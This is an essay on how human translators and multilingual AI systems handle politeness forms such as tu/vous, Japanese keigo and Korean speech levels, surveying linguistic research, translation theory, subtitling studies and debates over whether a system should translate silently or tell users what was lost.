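# How AI systems should handle forms of politeness and register that have no equivalent in another language

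## What languages oblige speakers to say about their relationship

Many languages require speakers to mark their relationship to the listener grammatically, even in ordinary sentences. French speakers have to choose between *tu* and *vous* when they ask someone a question. Korean speakers choose a verb ending, and Japanese speakers sometimes change the verb itself. In English, *you* works for both a child and a judge. Translators working into English from these languages therefore have to drop information about the relationship, which they have to find when translating the other way.

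Multilingual AI systems, meaning machine translators and chat assistants that run on large language models, face this problem whenever a sentence addresses somebody. A system can choose the nearest equivalent without comment, tell the user what it dropped or assumed, ask the user about the relationship, or follow a register (the variety of a language that suits a situation) that someone set beforehand. Which of these works best depends partly on how well a model can infer the relationship from context and partly on what the languages require. Linguists had described many of those requirements long before there were any models.

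### Two words for "you"

Linguists call the choice between a familiar "you" and a polite or distant one the T-V distinction, after the Latin pronouns *tu* and *vos*. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman proposed T and V as names for these pronouns in any language, such as French *tu* and *vous*, German *du* and *Sie*, and Spanish *tú* and *usted*.

Speakers of ancient Latin always addressed one person as *tu*. In the fourth century they began to address the Roman emperor with the plural *vos*, possibly because two emperors then shared the office, and possibly because plurality is an old metaphor for power. This use then spread down the social scale. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, depending on the language, European usage settled into what Brown and Gilman call the power semantic, a one-way rule under which the superior says T and receives V. Nobles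 said T to commoners and parents said T to their children, and both received V. Equals gave each other the same form, which was V in the upper classes and T in the lower.

Power could not explain why two people of the same rank sometimes exchange T and sometimes V, so Brown and Gilman added a second dimension, solidarity. Solidarity is the likeness between people who share a family, school, profession or cause. It is mutual (if you went to my school, I went to yours), so the pronouns that follow it are mutual too, with T used between people who are close and V between people who are not.

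The two dimensions can conflict. A waiter's lower rank calls for T from the customer, but the two are strangers, which calls for V. A parent's higher rank calls for V from the child, but their closeness calls for T. Brown and Gilman argued that over the previous hundred years solidarity had come to decide most of these conflicts, so that customer and waiter now exchange V while parent and child exchange T. Their main evidence was a questionnaire about six relationships that would once have followed the one-way rule. The rule still held in only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German and 27% of the Italian. The respondents were 50 French, 20 German and 11 Italian students in Boston, all men from upper-middle-class families in large cities, so the percentages describe a narrow, privileged group. The general trend looks right, though. Johannes Helmbrecht's much later *Politeness Distinctions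 in Pronouns* finds only one relationship in German where the pronoun is still one-way: adults say *du* to children and adolescents and receive *Sie*.

Power also still affects who may propose moving from V to T. According to Brown and Gilman, the offer comes more gracefully from the older or senior person. Two Germans who have agreed on *du* cannot go back to *Sie*, according to Helmbrecht, whereas Russians can switch from *vy* to *ty* and back as the mood or the topic changes.

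Polite forms of "you" are normal in Europe but unusual in the world as a whole. Helmbrecht's chapter in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* covers 207 languages. In 136 of them, the word for "you" shows no politeness distinction. Another 49 have two forms, 15 have more than two, and in the remaining 7 speakers mostly avoid pronouns when they want to be polite. Since the sample leans towards Europe and East and Southeast Asia, Helmbrecht also gives figures for a more representative subset, where about a quarter of languages have some such system and two thirds of those have two forms. That quarter counts languages rather than speakers, and it includes widely spoken ones such as Spanish, Hindi, French, Russian and Japanese. The figures also cover only pronouns, so a language that showed respect only on its verbs would be counted as having no politeness distinction.

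### Honorifics and speech levels

An honorific is a word or grammatical form that shows respect to the person addressed or the person spoken about. With French *vous*, these are the same person. Japanese has separate forms for showing respect to each, which matters for translation.

*敬語の指針* (2007), the official guidelines on Japanese honorific language (keigo) from Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs (文化審議会), sorted keigo into five types where schools had usually taught three. The verb "to go" shows why the finer division helps. The plain verb is *iku*. *Irassharu* raises the person who goes, and *ukagau* raises the person at the destination. *Mairu* shows courtesy to the listener without raising anybody in the sentence. The remaining two types are the polite endings *desu* and *masu*, which also show courtesy to the listener and fit almost any subject matter, and the prefix that beautifies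 a noun, as in *o-sake* for sake.

Suppose a speaker tells Professor Katō that they will visit Professor Tanaka the next day. With *ukagaimasu* the speaker honours Tanaka. With *mairimasu* the speaker shows special courtesy only to Katō, although the Council notes that many Japanese feel otherwise. If the speaker is visiting their younger brother instead, *mairimasu* is still correct, but *ukagaimasu* is a mistake because it raises the brother. A related rule forbids raising one's own side when speaking to outsiders, so children who tell a stranger that their father is going somewhere use a plain or humble verb, however much they respect him.

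Speakers also cannot stay neutral by leaving out honorifics. According to the Council, a sentence without keigo expresses a different relationship from a sentence with it, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

Korean makes the same two distinctions with different grammatical forms. The suffix *-si-* on the verb honours the subject of the sentence. Separately, the verb's ending marks the speech level, a graded style that shows the speaker's stance towards the listener. Grammars of Korean usually list six levels, two of which are fading from use. Textbooks assign the two main respectful levels by rank, with the deferential ending for clear superiors and the polite ending for equals and for superiors closer in rank. But *Indexicality and honorific speech level choice in Korean* (2005), a study of about eight hours of natural speech, found that people often alternated between the two endings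 within one stretch of talk to the same listener. Rank alone would not have predicted this, since nobody's rank had changed.

Javanese and Balinese speakers have two or more words for thousands of everyday things, and they choose between them by the status of speaker and listener. *Other ways of marking politeness*, a textbook chapter by the linguist Paul Kroeger on LibreTexts, gives Balinese examples including *makita* and *edot* ("want") and *sanganan* and *jaja* ("cake"), with the high word first in each pair. Vietnamese uses kinship nouns where English has pronouns. People may call a man *anh* ("elder brother") or *ông* ("grandfather") even if they are not related to him. Helmbrecht points out that the same nouns can mean "I" and "he" as well as "you", so Vietnamese speakers often have to work out their relationship to the listener before they can refer even to themselves.

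### In what sense this is untranslatable

The linguist Roman Jakobson argued in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) that languages differ in what they *must* convey, not in what they *may* convey. Whatever one language marks in its grammar, another can put into words. For example, Old Russian had a dual form for exactly two brothers, which English can express as "two brothers". This is a useful reason to doubt that politeness distinctions are untranslatable, as people often call them.

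Translation is harder when the target language requires information that the source sentence leaves out. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, because the Russian noun and verb have to express these details. Jakobson adds that an English speaker might find the question about the worker's sex irrelevant or indiscreet, while the Russian sentence must specify it.

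Jakobson allows translators to avoid some of the choices that grammar forces on them by giving the reader both alternatives, as in "She has either one or more than one brother." This works for statements about brothers but not for address, because saying "you" to somebody is itself a way of treating them, and a speaker can't greet a colleague with both *tu* and *vous* and let the colleague choose.

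English speakers can put off choosing how to address someone. Brown and Gilman describe a new American PhD who feels presumptuous using a former teacher's first name and stiff saying "Professor". He can avoid names and say only "you" until everyone has got used to his new status. A French speaker in his position has to choose between *tu* and *vous*, even in a command with no pronoun, because the verb form shows the choice. *Dites quelque chose* ("Say something"), for example, is the *vous* form.

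The manner of expression, then, accounts for most of what is hard to translate. Kroeger's chapter explains that honorific markers have no descriptive content, meaning that they do not change what a sentence reports about the world. An English version that drops them can therefore be wholly accurate about the facts. A translator who wants to keep the respect can use "sir", a surname or a more formal style, which translators call compensation. But "sir" is conspicuous in English, while *vous* goes unnoticed in a French shop, so the translation draws attention to politeness that was unremarkable in the original.

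Jakobson called only poetry "untranslatable", but he thought grammatical categories also matter a great deal in jokes, dreams and magic. They can matter in drama too. Racine's noble characters strictly follow the rules for choosing between *tu* and *vous*. Brown and Gilman found only two expressive departures from those rules in *Andromaque* and two in *Phèdre*, all at climaxes of feeling. An English audience hears "you" both before and after the climax, so it can't hear the change of pronoun.

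### "Where are you going?"

One short question shows how these systems meet in practice. The Hindi versions below address a man.

| Language | Form | Who might hear it |
|---|---|---|
| French | *Tu vas où ?* | a friend, a relative, a child |
| French | *Où allez-vous ?* | a stranger, an official, or any group of people |
| Hindi | *Tū kahā̃ jā rahā hai?* | an intimate or a small child; insulting to most other people |
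| Hindi | *Tum kahā̃ jā rahe ho?* | a friend, a younger relative, a junior |
| Hindi | *Āp kahā̃ jā rahe haĩ?* | an elder, a stranger, a superior |
| Korean | *Eodi ga?* | a close friend, someone younger |
| Korean | *Eodi gayo?* | an acquaintance; polite, with no added honour to the person going |
| Korean | *Eodi gaseyo?* | an older person or a customer; polite, and honours the person going |
| Korean | *Eodi gasimnikka?* | the same people on a formal occasion |
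| Japanese | *Doko iku no?* | family, friends |
| Japanese | *Doko e ikimasu ka?* | an acquaintance or colleague |
| Japanese | *Dochira e irasshaimasu ka?* | a customer, a superior |

None of the Korean or Japanese sentences contains a word for "you". The verb does all the work.

All twelve translate back into English as "Where are you going?", so a granddaughter's *Eodi gaseyo?* and a drinking companion's *Eodi ga?* become identical. This is loss, which occurs when the source language marks a social distinction that the target language cannot mark in the same way.

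A translator working from English faces a forced choice when the target language requires a social marking that the source text does not supply. Three Hindi sentences are available, and the English gives no ground for preferring one. Hindi also requires a choice of gender, as Russian does, since the verb would be *rahī* rather than *rahe* if the listener were a woman. A translation from Hindi to French that passes through English loses the *āp* and then has to guess between *tu* and *vous*. Jakobson reports a colleague's comparison of such chains to a series of bad currency exchanges. He also notes that the loss shrinks as the context gets richer. Here a single word can be enough, since "Where are you going, Grandmother?" rules out most of the options in the table.

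In the remaining case, both languages mark the relationship but divide it differently. Hindi has three forms of "you" and French has two. *Āp* usually becomes *vous* and *tū* usually becomes *tu*, but *tum* has no single equivalent. Between school friends it becomes *tu*. An older customer may also say *tum* to a young shop assistant, who answers with *āp*, and in French both would say *vous*. The French is correct but no longer shows the inequality between the speakers. In translation from French, *tu* could become *tum* or *tū*, and the wrong choice can be an insult.

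Languages with the same number of address forms can use them differently. French and German have two each, but Helmbrecht observes that a French son-in-law keeps saying *vous* to his wife's mother, while a German one says *du*. A translator who always turned *vous* into *Sie* would make an ordinary French family sound estranged. Brown and Gilman's questionnaire suggests a broader pattern, at least for the late 1950s. German speakers used T according to family ties, while French speakers used it more readily with fellow students, fellow clerks and fellow soldiers.

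### Norms that move

Each of these descriptions applies to a particular period. Brown and Gilman reported in 1960 that in Hindi-speaking couples one spouse said T and received V, but that progressive couples had begun to use T with each other. In 1793 the French revolutionary authorities condemned V as a feudal remnant and ordered everyone to use T, but V later came back.

Sweden's change in forms of address lasted. Polite Swedish used to avoid "you" by referring to the listener in the third person with a title, roughly "Could I ask Mr Johnson to…". The pronoun *ni* existed, but many people found it condescending. In 1967 Bror Rexed, the new head of the national medical board, announced that he would say *du* to all his staff. His announcement came to symbolize the du-reform, a shift already under way, and within a decade or so *du* was the normal word for nearly anybody. Swedish speakers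 in Finland still use the polite form now and then. So *du* suits an email in Stockholm today but not most conversations between strangers in a novel set there in 1950. Malay is an example of how little planning can achieve on its own. Language planners coined *anda* as the neutral "you" that Malay lacked, but Kroeger's chapter notes that people rarely use it in conversation.

Spanish forms of address vary more by place than over time. In Spain, *tú* is the familiar form and *usted* the polite one. In Argentina, the familiar form is *vos*, which was once a respectful pronoun, and *tú* sounds foreign or bookish. Some Uruguayans use both *tú* and *vos*. In Costa Rica and highland Colombia, friends, spouses and parents may say *usted* to one another without coldness, so a rule that equates *usted* with distance is wrong there.

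Japanese usage also varies with age, sex and region. In a 2006 government survey cited by the Council for Cultural Affairs, about 70 to 80% of women in every age group said *o-bentō* for a packed lunch, with the beautifying prefix, against 10 to 30% of men. People in the Kansai region around Osaka use a respectful verb ending, *-haru*, for their own fathers, which standard Japanese does not allow. The Japan Times (2024) reported a survey in which more than half of people in their teens, twenties and thirties said they could not use keigo properly. Practice can also be simpler than the official description. *接客場面における敬語の使用* (羽鳥, 2026), a study of customer service in Japan, found that staff relied on a handful of set phrases and seldom used the more complex forms.

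Pronoun use differs between individuals even within one narrow group. Brown and Gilman gave their French students a test of political attitudes and found that those who said T to more kinds of people held more radical views. The rank correlation was .96, but it was calculated from only seven group averages, and averaging tends to make a relationship look stronger than it is among individuals. Still, listeners could learn something about the speaker, as well as the relationship, from the choice of pronoun.

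The Council for Cultural Affairs declines to prescribe one fixed form for each kind of listener. One of its examples is an employee who mentions the section chief to the department head, who outranks them both. Some Japanese speakers would use no honorifics for the chief, because the department head has no reason to look up to him. Others would use them, because they think honoring the chief honors the department head even more. The Council sees merit in both views and says the choice should depend on the situation and on how close the three people are.

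## Position one: choose an equivalent and say nothing

The simplest way to handle a politeness form is to use whatever serves the same social purpose in the other language, without comment. When a Paris shop assistant addresses a customer as *vous*, the English version has "you", with no note about the formal pronoun. Subtitles, manuals and most novels handle forms of address this way. Translation theorists have defended the practice in some detail, though it can look careless because it drops information without telling the reader. Their reasons apply to machines as much as to people.

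### Why a translator might keep quiet

The best-known argument comes from Bible translation. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) distinguished formal from dynamic equivalence. A translator who wants formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the original, and usually has to add notes. A translator who wants dynamic equivalence tries to put the new readers in substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers had. Nida described the result as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message". In one of his examples, Paul asks the Romans to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that people then greeted each other this way, while J. B. Phillips's English New Testament has them shake hands.

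By Nida's standard, plain "you" is the faithful translation of the *vous* used in a French shop, because "sir" would stand out to English readers in a way that *vous* does not to French ones. Translators still can't drop respect whenever it is awkward. Nida also wanted sarcasm and irony to survive, and he wanted each character's words to immediately show features such as social class, so a translator who gave a countess and her maid the same English would fail his test.

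Juliane House, a German translation scholar, thinks Nida's test is unusable because nobody has found a way to measure whether two audiences responded alike. Her own theory still supports a similar practice. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, separates overt translation, which lets readers see a foreign text from outside, from covert translation, which works in the new culture as the original worked in the old one. A covert translation must match the original's function and genre but may depart from its wording and register. For House, register includes the social power and distance between participants, which T and V mark, so the translator may change how the text marks distance if it still serves the same function.

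House uses the term "cultural filter" for the changes a translator makes to a text to account for differences in how the two communities communicate. She argues that translators should base these changes on cross-cultural research, not intuition, and should assume the two cultures are compatible until they have evidence otherwise. If a translator applies the filter at random, House considers the result a "covert version" and no longer a translation.

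The argument is strongest for a text like a telephone manual. *Address pronouns as a problem in French–Swedish translation and translation revision* (Künzli, 2009) describes a study in which ten people translated a France Telecom user guide into Swedish. The French guide addresses the buyer as *vous* throughout, but the two Swedish guides to similar products that Künzli gave the translators both used *du*. This is the kind of evidence House asks for. *Du* gives a Swedish buyer the normal tone of a Swedish manual, just as *vous* gives a French buyer the normal tone of a French one. A note that the French original was more formal would not help someone install a fax machine.

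The theory of compensation covers the cases where plain "you" would lose too much. According to *Compensation*, a textbook chapter by Cragie, Higgins and Gambarotta, translators compensate when any conventional translation would cause an unacceptable loss and they choose to introduce a less unacceptable one instead. The University of Cambridge's *Equivalence and Translation Loss*, a guide for language students, compares translation to a machine. Every machine loses some energy, and a good engineer reduces the loss and controls where it occurs. On this view, a translator who says nothing has still decided which features of the original to respect and which to sacrifice.

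### The tools English has

English speakers mark closeness mostly with nouns. The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals, lists "love" and first names as familiar, and "sir", "madam", titles and surnames as polite. The Forward's *Phil We Hardly Knew Ye or Should We Say Vous* adds nicknames. A man may be Mr Jones to strangers, Henry to people who know him a little and Hank only to his friends, so English has three levels where French pronouns have two.

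An English title can replace a grammatical construction in another language. Polish speakers may address a priest or a parent in the third person, using a noun where English uses "you". One soap opera subtitled *Proboszcz nie przesadza?*, literally "Isn't the parish priest exaggerating?", as "Aren't you exaggerating, father?" Nothing is missing from that subtitle, and an English viewer would not suspect that the grammar had changed.

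The other devices change the sentence itself. In these pairs, the left sentence is for a friend and the right one is for a client or a superior.

| Device | To a friend | To a client or superior |
|---|---|---|
| Names | *Hast du kurz Zeit?* "Have you got a minute, Anna?" | *Haben Sie kurz Zeit?* "Have you got a minute, Dr Weber?" |
| Modal verbs and hedges | *Mado akete.* "Open the window." | *Mado o akete itadakemasen ka?* "Could I ask you to open the window?" |
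| Contractions | *Ich kann dir nicht helfen.* "I can't help you." | *Ich kann Ihnen nicht helfen.* "I cannot help you." |
| Sentence length | *Seoryu bonae jwo.* "Send me the papers." | *Seoryu-reul bonae jusigi baramnida.* "We would be grateful if you could send us the documents." |

These tools are imprecise. "I cannot help you" is firmer as well as more formal than "I can't help you", but the German sentence with *Ihnen* is no firmer than the one with *dir*. *Haben Sie kurz Zeit?* doesn't include the name "Dr Weber", so the translator has to find it elsewhere in the text or leave it out. Hedging and length are easier to justify in the Japanese and Korean examples, because the polite sentences there are already longer and less direct than the plain ones, so the English hedge translates something the speaker said.

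Translators can also mark politeness in a different part of the text. *A descriptive framework for compensation* (Harvey, 1995) sets out three axes, and the topographical axis concerns where in the text the compensation goes. For example, a French letter with a dozen uses of *vous* can become an English letter that opens with "Dear Professor Martin", closes with "Yours sincerely" and has a dozen ordinary "you"s in between.

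In a comic-book example from the University of Cambridge guide, a translator uses register to make up for an English idiom that readers might not recognise. In the French text, an English character who is asked why he talks backwards replies with a word-for-word French version of "I beg your pardon". Many Spanish readers might miss the joke, because for a long time they were more likely to have learned French than English. But the Spanish reply, *Le ruego me perdone*, is also a stock phrase from business letters, and it is funny because nobody talks like that.

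Under the guide's rule for additions, a translator may add information if the source text confirms it, if it matters to the text, and if the reader could not recover it in some other way. "Aren't you exaggerating, father?" easily meets these conditions. They are harder to meet when the use of the pronoun is itself the event in the scene.

### When the pronoun is the event

A French speaker proposes moving from *vous* to *tu* by asking *On se tutoie ?* If the two people have just met, a translator can use "Call me Claire." But French colleagues can use first names and still say *vous*. One reader of the blog languagehat described a French thesis supervisor who was on first-name terms with his whole department and still said *vous* to its retired head. If those two agreed to use *tu*, "Call me Claire" would make no sense, and the translator would need something vaguer, such as "We needn't be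 so formal."

The translator Ros Schwartz faced a harder version of this problem in *Orlanda*, a novel by the Belgian writer Jacqueline Harpman. A prim woman of thirty-five slips from *vous* to *tu* with a young man, he points it out, and she blushes. They already use first names, so the English could not mark the change by switching to them. Schwartz had the man say that she had "become quite familiar" with him, and added that the woman had put her hand on his arm without realising, which does not happen in the French.

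The blogger languagehat, in *Cultural Adaptation*, thought this went too far and said that a translator should translate what the author wrote. One reader defended the touch because English speakers guard their personal space much as French speakers guard *vous*. Another replied that a touch is over in a moment, while people who move to *tu* rarely go back. A third pointed out that the French reader can notice the *tu* before the man mentions it, whereas the English reader learns about the hand only afterwards. Several would have preferred a spoken equivalent, with her calling him "dear".

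The Cambridge rule fairly clearly favors "dear" over the gesture here. Harpman's text confirms that the woman has become more familiar, and the change matters to the story, but nothing in the text confirms the gesture. "Dear" is also an invention, but a smaller one, and it keeps the slip in her words, where Harpman put it.

Hebrew subtitles have handled a similar problem without adding any action. Hebrew pronouns distinguish sex and number but not politeness. *Terms of Address in The Second-Person Singular and Their Translation* (Chemouni, 2016) examines the Hebrew subtitles of two French films set in schools, *Entre les murs* and *La Journée de la jupe*. In the first, a pupil breaks a serious rule by saying *tu* to the teacher, and the characters discuss it using the verb *tutoyer*, "to say *tu*". The subtitler consistently translated this with a Hebrew verb that means "to be impudent".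 Viewers miss the pronoun distinction but still understand that the pupil has given offence, so the punishment that follows makes sense.

Smaller cases are often harder, because no character remarks on the change. In The Observer, the translator Daniel Hahn discusses the line *T'es fatigué, toi ?*, which a dictionary would translate as "Are you tired?" *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) takes the example from an essay by Victoria Livingstone. The form *fatigué* shows that the person is male. More importantly, the familiar pronoun marks a change between the characters, who were more formal with each other earlier in the book. Hahn argues that a translator has to interpret the line and decide which of these elements matter most.

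English can convey some of that. *T'es* is a clipped spoken form of *tu es*, and "You tired, then?" is clipped as well. The reader will hear it as a change only if the character has previously spoken in full, careful sentences, so the translator has to make the earlier dialogue stiff enough for the question to stand out. The equivalent of this one pronoun then depends on several chapters of dialogue. A person translating the whole novel can arrange that, but a system that receives only this line will produce "Are you tired?", which is correct but shows no change.

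### What translators do in practice

Film and television give the best counts, though not of pronouns themselves. Szarkowska (2007), in *Why are some forms of address not omitted in subtitling?*, counted vocatives in 20 episodes of three Polish soap operas with English subtitles, about 100,000 words in all. Vocatives are the names and titles that speakers use to call or address somebody, as in "It's alright, Kate." On average the subtitles left out 31% of them, with rates from 18% to 45% across the four sets of subtitles she compared. Subtitlers have little room, and a name is easy to cut. But names and titles are also the main tools English has for replacing a lost pronoun, so subtitlers are under pressure to cut the words they would need to compensate.

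Szarkowska also found that subtitlers added vocatives where the Polish had none, particularly when a character switched between the familiar *ty* and the formal *pan* or *pani*. In one scene Józek greets Hania casually while she is serving him beer, and she answers with *pan*. The subtitle reads "Please make up your mind, sir", and his reply is "What's with the flippin' 'sir'?" A few lines later she goes back to *ty*, but the subtitle, "What did you think?", doesn't show the change. Then he leaves with a formal *pani*, which becomes "Goodbye, miss." In this scene the subtitles mark the moves towards formality but not the move back, probably because English has "sir" and "miss" for the first and no equally convenient word for the second. Szarkowska gives examples of these additions but no rate, so the 31% measures only what subtitlers took out.

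Chemouni found similar selectiveness in Hebrew subtitles. The subtitler compensated when a pupil broke the rules of address and the plot depended on the reaction. Early in *La Journée de la jupe*, the subtitle even makes a pupil ruder than he is in French, so that the teacher's order to go to the principal's office seems reasonable. But pupils can also challenge a teacher while keeping to *vous*, and the Hebrew does not convey that. After a gun appears in the classroom, the teacher switches between *vous* and *tu*, sometimes from compassion and sometimes as a threat. The Hebrew loses most of these shifts, and viewers have to rely on faces and voices. Chemouni worked scene by scene and did not calculate rates, but it is believable that subtitlers repair the loss when the story would otherwise stop making sense.

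Literary translators vary in how much they do to convey politeness, though they might be expected to do more because readers of a printed play or novel have no faces or voices to go by. In *Huis Clos*, Sartre's play about three people shut in a room in hell, the characters constantly switch between *tu* and *vous* as they work out their positions. *Social deixis in the translation of dramatic discourse* (1999) finds that the English version inevitably makes the relationships less explicit and brings in other signs of them. A Lund University thesis, *(im)Politeness and Honorification, in Japanese Translation*, compares three translations of Haruki Murakami's novel *Norwegian Wood*. The English and Swedish translators embellished freely, at times excessively, to show the politeness of the Japanese, while the Spanish translator took a more passive approach.

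Translators also differ when the target language forces them to choose. *Forms of address and (im)politeness* (2022) examined how amateur fan subtitlers translated English "you" into Polish. They tended to ignore Polish norms of address, and the study describes the result as foreignising. In effect, the viewer hears Poles being addressed the way Americans are. A translator need not intend this. It happens when they have no cultural filter and do not notice the lack.

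### What the position depends on

Choosing silently works only when an equivalent exists, and often one does. In the French-to-German part of Künzli's project, participants translated *vous* as *Sie* and never raised the question of address while thinking aloud. English has good equivalents for a neutral *vous* and for most single titles. It has none for a play like *Huis Clos*, where the characters shift between *tu* and *vous* throughout and repeating "sir" would become tiresome within a page.

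House raised a further doubt in 2001. She suspected that, under the influence of English, translators were beginning to skip the cultural filter, so that German readers, for instance, would increasingly get texts that kept anglophone habits of address and argument. This was the hypothesis of a research project that did not yet have results. If she was right, a translation may read smoothly even though it has replaced one community's manners with another's.

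The translator must also know the relationship between the speakers. This hardly matters from French to English, because "you" suits everyone and a wrong guess only adds an unnecessary "sir". From English to French, the translator must choose between *tu* and *vous* whenever the text addresses someone. German requires a similar choice. Harold Pinter's *The Caretaker* is about three men in one house whose hostility is often unspoken, and a German translator has to decide who says *du* to whom and when. *Social deixis in the translation of dramatic discourse* concludes that the German makes explicit some attitudes that the English leaves open, and rules out other readings. Pinter's translator could study the whole play before choosing, but a translation system given only "Can you send it today?" has much less context.

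Knowing the audience does not guarantee a consistent choice either. In Künzli's experiment, seven of the ten translators used *du* throughout the telephone manual, and the other three each mixed two forms. One of them, a student, could not decide whether to use the polite *Ni* or whether to capitalize it. She rephrased sentences to avoid the question, then settled on the capitalized form because she had started that way, but her finished text still had both spellings.

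Ten other professionals revised a Swedish draft of a French wine merchant's letter, in which the first translator had used *Ni*. Six of them kept it, although *du* is standard in Swedish advertising. Künzli suggests that some may have disliked *Ni* but felt unable to justify a change, since revisers are supposed to have a reason for every correction. The groups were small and the texts differed. Still, whoever chooses first seems to have a lot of influence over the final form, which is worrying if human checkers are expected to correct a machine's choice of pronoun.

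Lastly, the reader must not need to know that a choice was made. A person installing a telephone does not. A person reading a novel for pleasure may not, although Peter Newmark, whose criticism of Nida appears in *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996), thought Nida too considerate to readers at the author's expense. Newmark wanted translators of expressive texts to stay closer to the original even if some readers failed to understand. (Lawrence Venuti's objection to invisible translators is partly political: he wants readers to see who shaped the text.)

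This assumption fails most often in correspondence. Suppose a Korean supplier has been writing to a British buyer in the ordinary polite style and, after a dispute about a late payment, switches to a stiff, ceremonious one. The English translations are all courteous, so the buyer sees no change and sends a cheerful reply. Unlike the reader of a novel, the buyer has to act on the relationship, and the translation has left out information about it. House herself calls covert translation "more deceptive" than overt translation. She is describing how the two kinds work, but for this buyer the deception is a practical problem.

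Nida's own check does not help the buyer either. He says a bilingual and bicultural person could justifiably call a dynamic translation "just the way we would say it". Publishers can find such a person, but most people who use a translation system do so because they don't know both languages and cultures and have no one to ask who does.

How much the reader needs to know therefore depends on what the translation is for. Harvey (1998) argues in *Compensation and the brief in a non-literary translation* that, outside literature, the translator's decisions about compensation depend largely on the brief, the client's specification for the job. Without a brief, the translator has to guess at the purpose as well as the relationship.

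### Who answers for a silent choice

*AI can translate words, but doesn't bear responsibility, experts say* (Lee, 2026) reports on an international translators' summit that the Literature Translation Institute of Korea held in Seoul in August 2026. The speakers talked about who should bear responsibility for a translation and spent little time on whether AI translates well. Lee Sang-bin, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, said that an AI system feels no guilt about choosing a word, "nor can it step forward and take responsibility for the result". He defended the slowness of human translators because they take responsibility during the time they spend hesitating. The novelist and translator Moon Ji-hyuk called good translation "choosing one responsible failure among countless impossible choices", and said human translation is valuable because translators can explain their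 choices and bear the consequences.

For forms of address, the objection is that a system that translates "you" as *tu* makes a social decision on someone's behalf, and nobody takes responsibility for it.

The obvious reply is that human translators also choose silently. The buyer of a Swedish telephone doesn't know who chose *du*, and wouldn't complain if they did. Human translators can't always explain their choices, either. Künzli's student capitalized *Ni* because she had begun that way, which explains the choice more than it justifies it. Some of his revisers may have kept a form they disliked because they couldn't say what was wrong with it.

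AI systems can leave a record of their reasoning. A commenter on languagehat's 2025 post about AI translation reproduced the reasoning that Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote out before translating a short English phrase into Dutch. The model went back and forth over whether Dutch nouns are capitalized, much as the student had over *Ni*. It wrongly concluded that they all are, as in German, and its translation included a capital that did not belong there. Anyone who read the reasoning could see where the error came from.

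I think the reply succeeds against the claim that silence is irresponsible in itself, but it is weaker against Moon's second requirement, that somebody bears the consequences. A client can refuse to pay a translator or ask for a different one, and a translator who has caused offence will remember it. With an AI system, the consequences would have to fall on the company that runs it, and a user who never learns that a choice was made won't know to complain. A system's habit of choosing *du* would also affect all its users, far more people than one translator's clients.

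Relying on a human checker is a poor solution. At the same summit, the translator and poet Stine An warned against arrangements that make translators responsible for correcting a text they did not create, and Künzli's study of revisers suggests that such checkers would often leave the pronouns unchanged. It would be better for the system to record the reason for each choice and give it to any user who asks. The translation itself could still appear without comment, as Nida wanted, though this would help only users who already suspect that a choice was made.

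## Position two: tell the user what was lost or assumed

The British buyer did not notice that the Korean supplier had turned cold. The system could have added one sentence saying that the supplier had changed speech styles. A flag like this tells the user what the translation dropped or, in the other direction, what it assumed.

### The case for notes

Most arguments for notes come from people who worked on literature and thought readers were missing something. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), the American translator and theorist Lawrence Venuti argued that English-language publishers and reviewers value a translation most when it reads like an English original. Readers then forget that a translator made choices, and the text loses what was foreign about it. Venuti called this domestication. He preferred foreignization, which lets readers notice that the text comes from elsewhere.

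Venuti gives a reason to show the loss of a pronoun, but his remedies are little help with *vous*. They mostly work inside the text, through unusual vocabulary or sentences that follow the original closely. The only other "you" in English is "thou", which was once the familiar form but now sounds solemn and biblical, so many readers would think it was the formal one.

In a 1955 essay on translating Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, Vladimir Nabokov asked for "footnotes reaching up like skyscrapers to the top of this or that page". His own English *Onegin* (1964) gave up Pushkin's rhymes for literal accuracy and filled two of its four volumes with commentary. A note can help with Tatiana's love letter to Onegin, which begins with the formal *vy*, moves to *ty* partway through and returns to *vy* in the closing lines. In modern English, the pronoun is "you" throughout. A translator can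 try to make the middle of the letter warmer, or can tell the reader where the pronoun changes. The note adds nothing to the letter itself, whereas Ros Schwartz had to invent a hand on an arm to show the same kind of slip in *Orlanda*.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah called this kind of work "thick translation" in his 1993 essay of that name. He was thinking of proverbs in Twi, a language of Ghana, whose literal English versions can leave a reader with no idea when people say them or what they mean by them. A thick translation adds notes and glosses that explain this. Forms of address pose a similar problem. Calling *vous* "the formal pronoun" is accurate, but it explains little to a reader who doesn't know whether French people say it to their dentists or their mothers-in-law.

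Appiah had classrooms in mind, and Nabokov expected patient readers. Someone using a translation app to deal with an unpaid invoice isn't studying the text and has less patience, so the app's note has to be about one sentence long. The app can still keep the translation and the explanation as separate texts, so that the translation stays natural and the explanation can be blunt.

Translators can also leave the original form in place. English editions of Japanese comics often keep the suffixes that follow names, such as the ordinary polite *-san*, the affectionate *-chan* and the very respectful *-sama*, and the publisher Del Rey printed a guide to them at the front of its volumes. English readers can then see when a girl stops adding *-san* to a boy's name. They have to learn the system first, which makes sense for a series of twenty volumes but much less for a single email. The method also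 works only for forms that stand apart from the rest of the sentence, so a translator can't use it for the *-si-* inside a Korean verb.

### When interpreters explain

Interpreters have had to turn these ideas into working rules because they translate live for people who will act on what they hear. Their codes require them to preserve register. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) bars interpreters from changing the level of language, even to make a question easier to understand or more socially acceptable. If an attorney says "Tell the jury", the interpreter may not turn it into "Can you please tell the jury?" Jurors judge a witness's intelligence and credibility partly by style, so they should get the same impression they would if they understood the witness directly.

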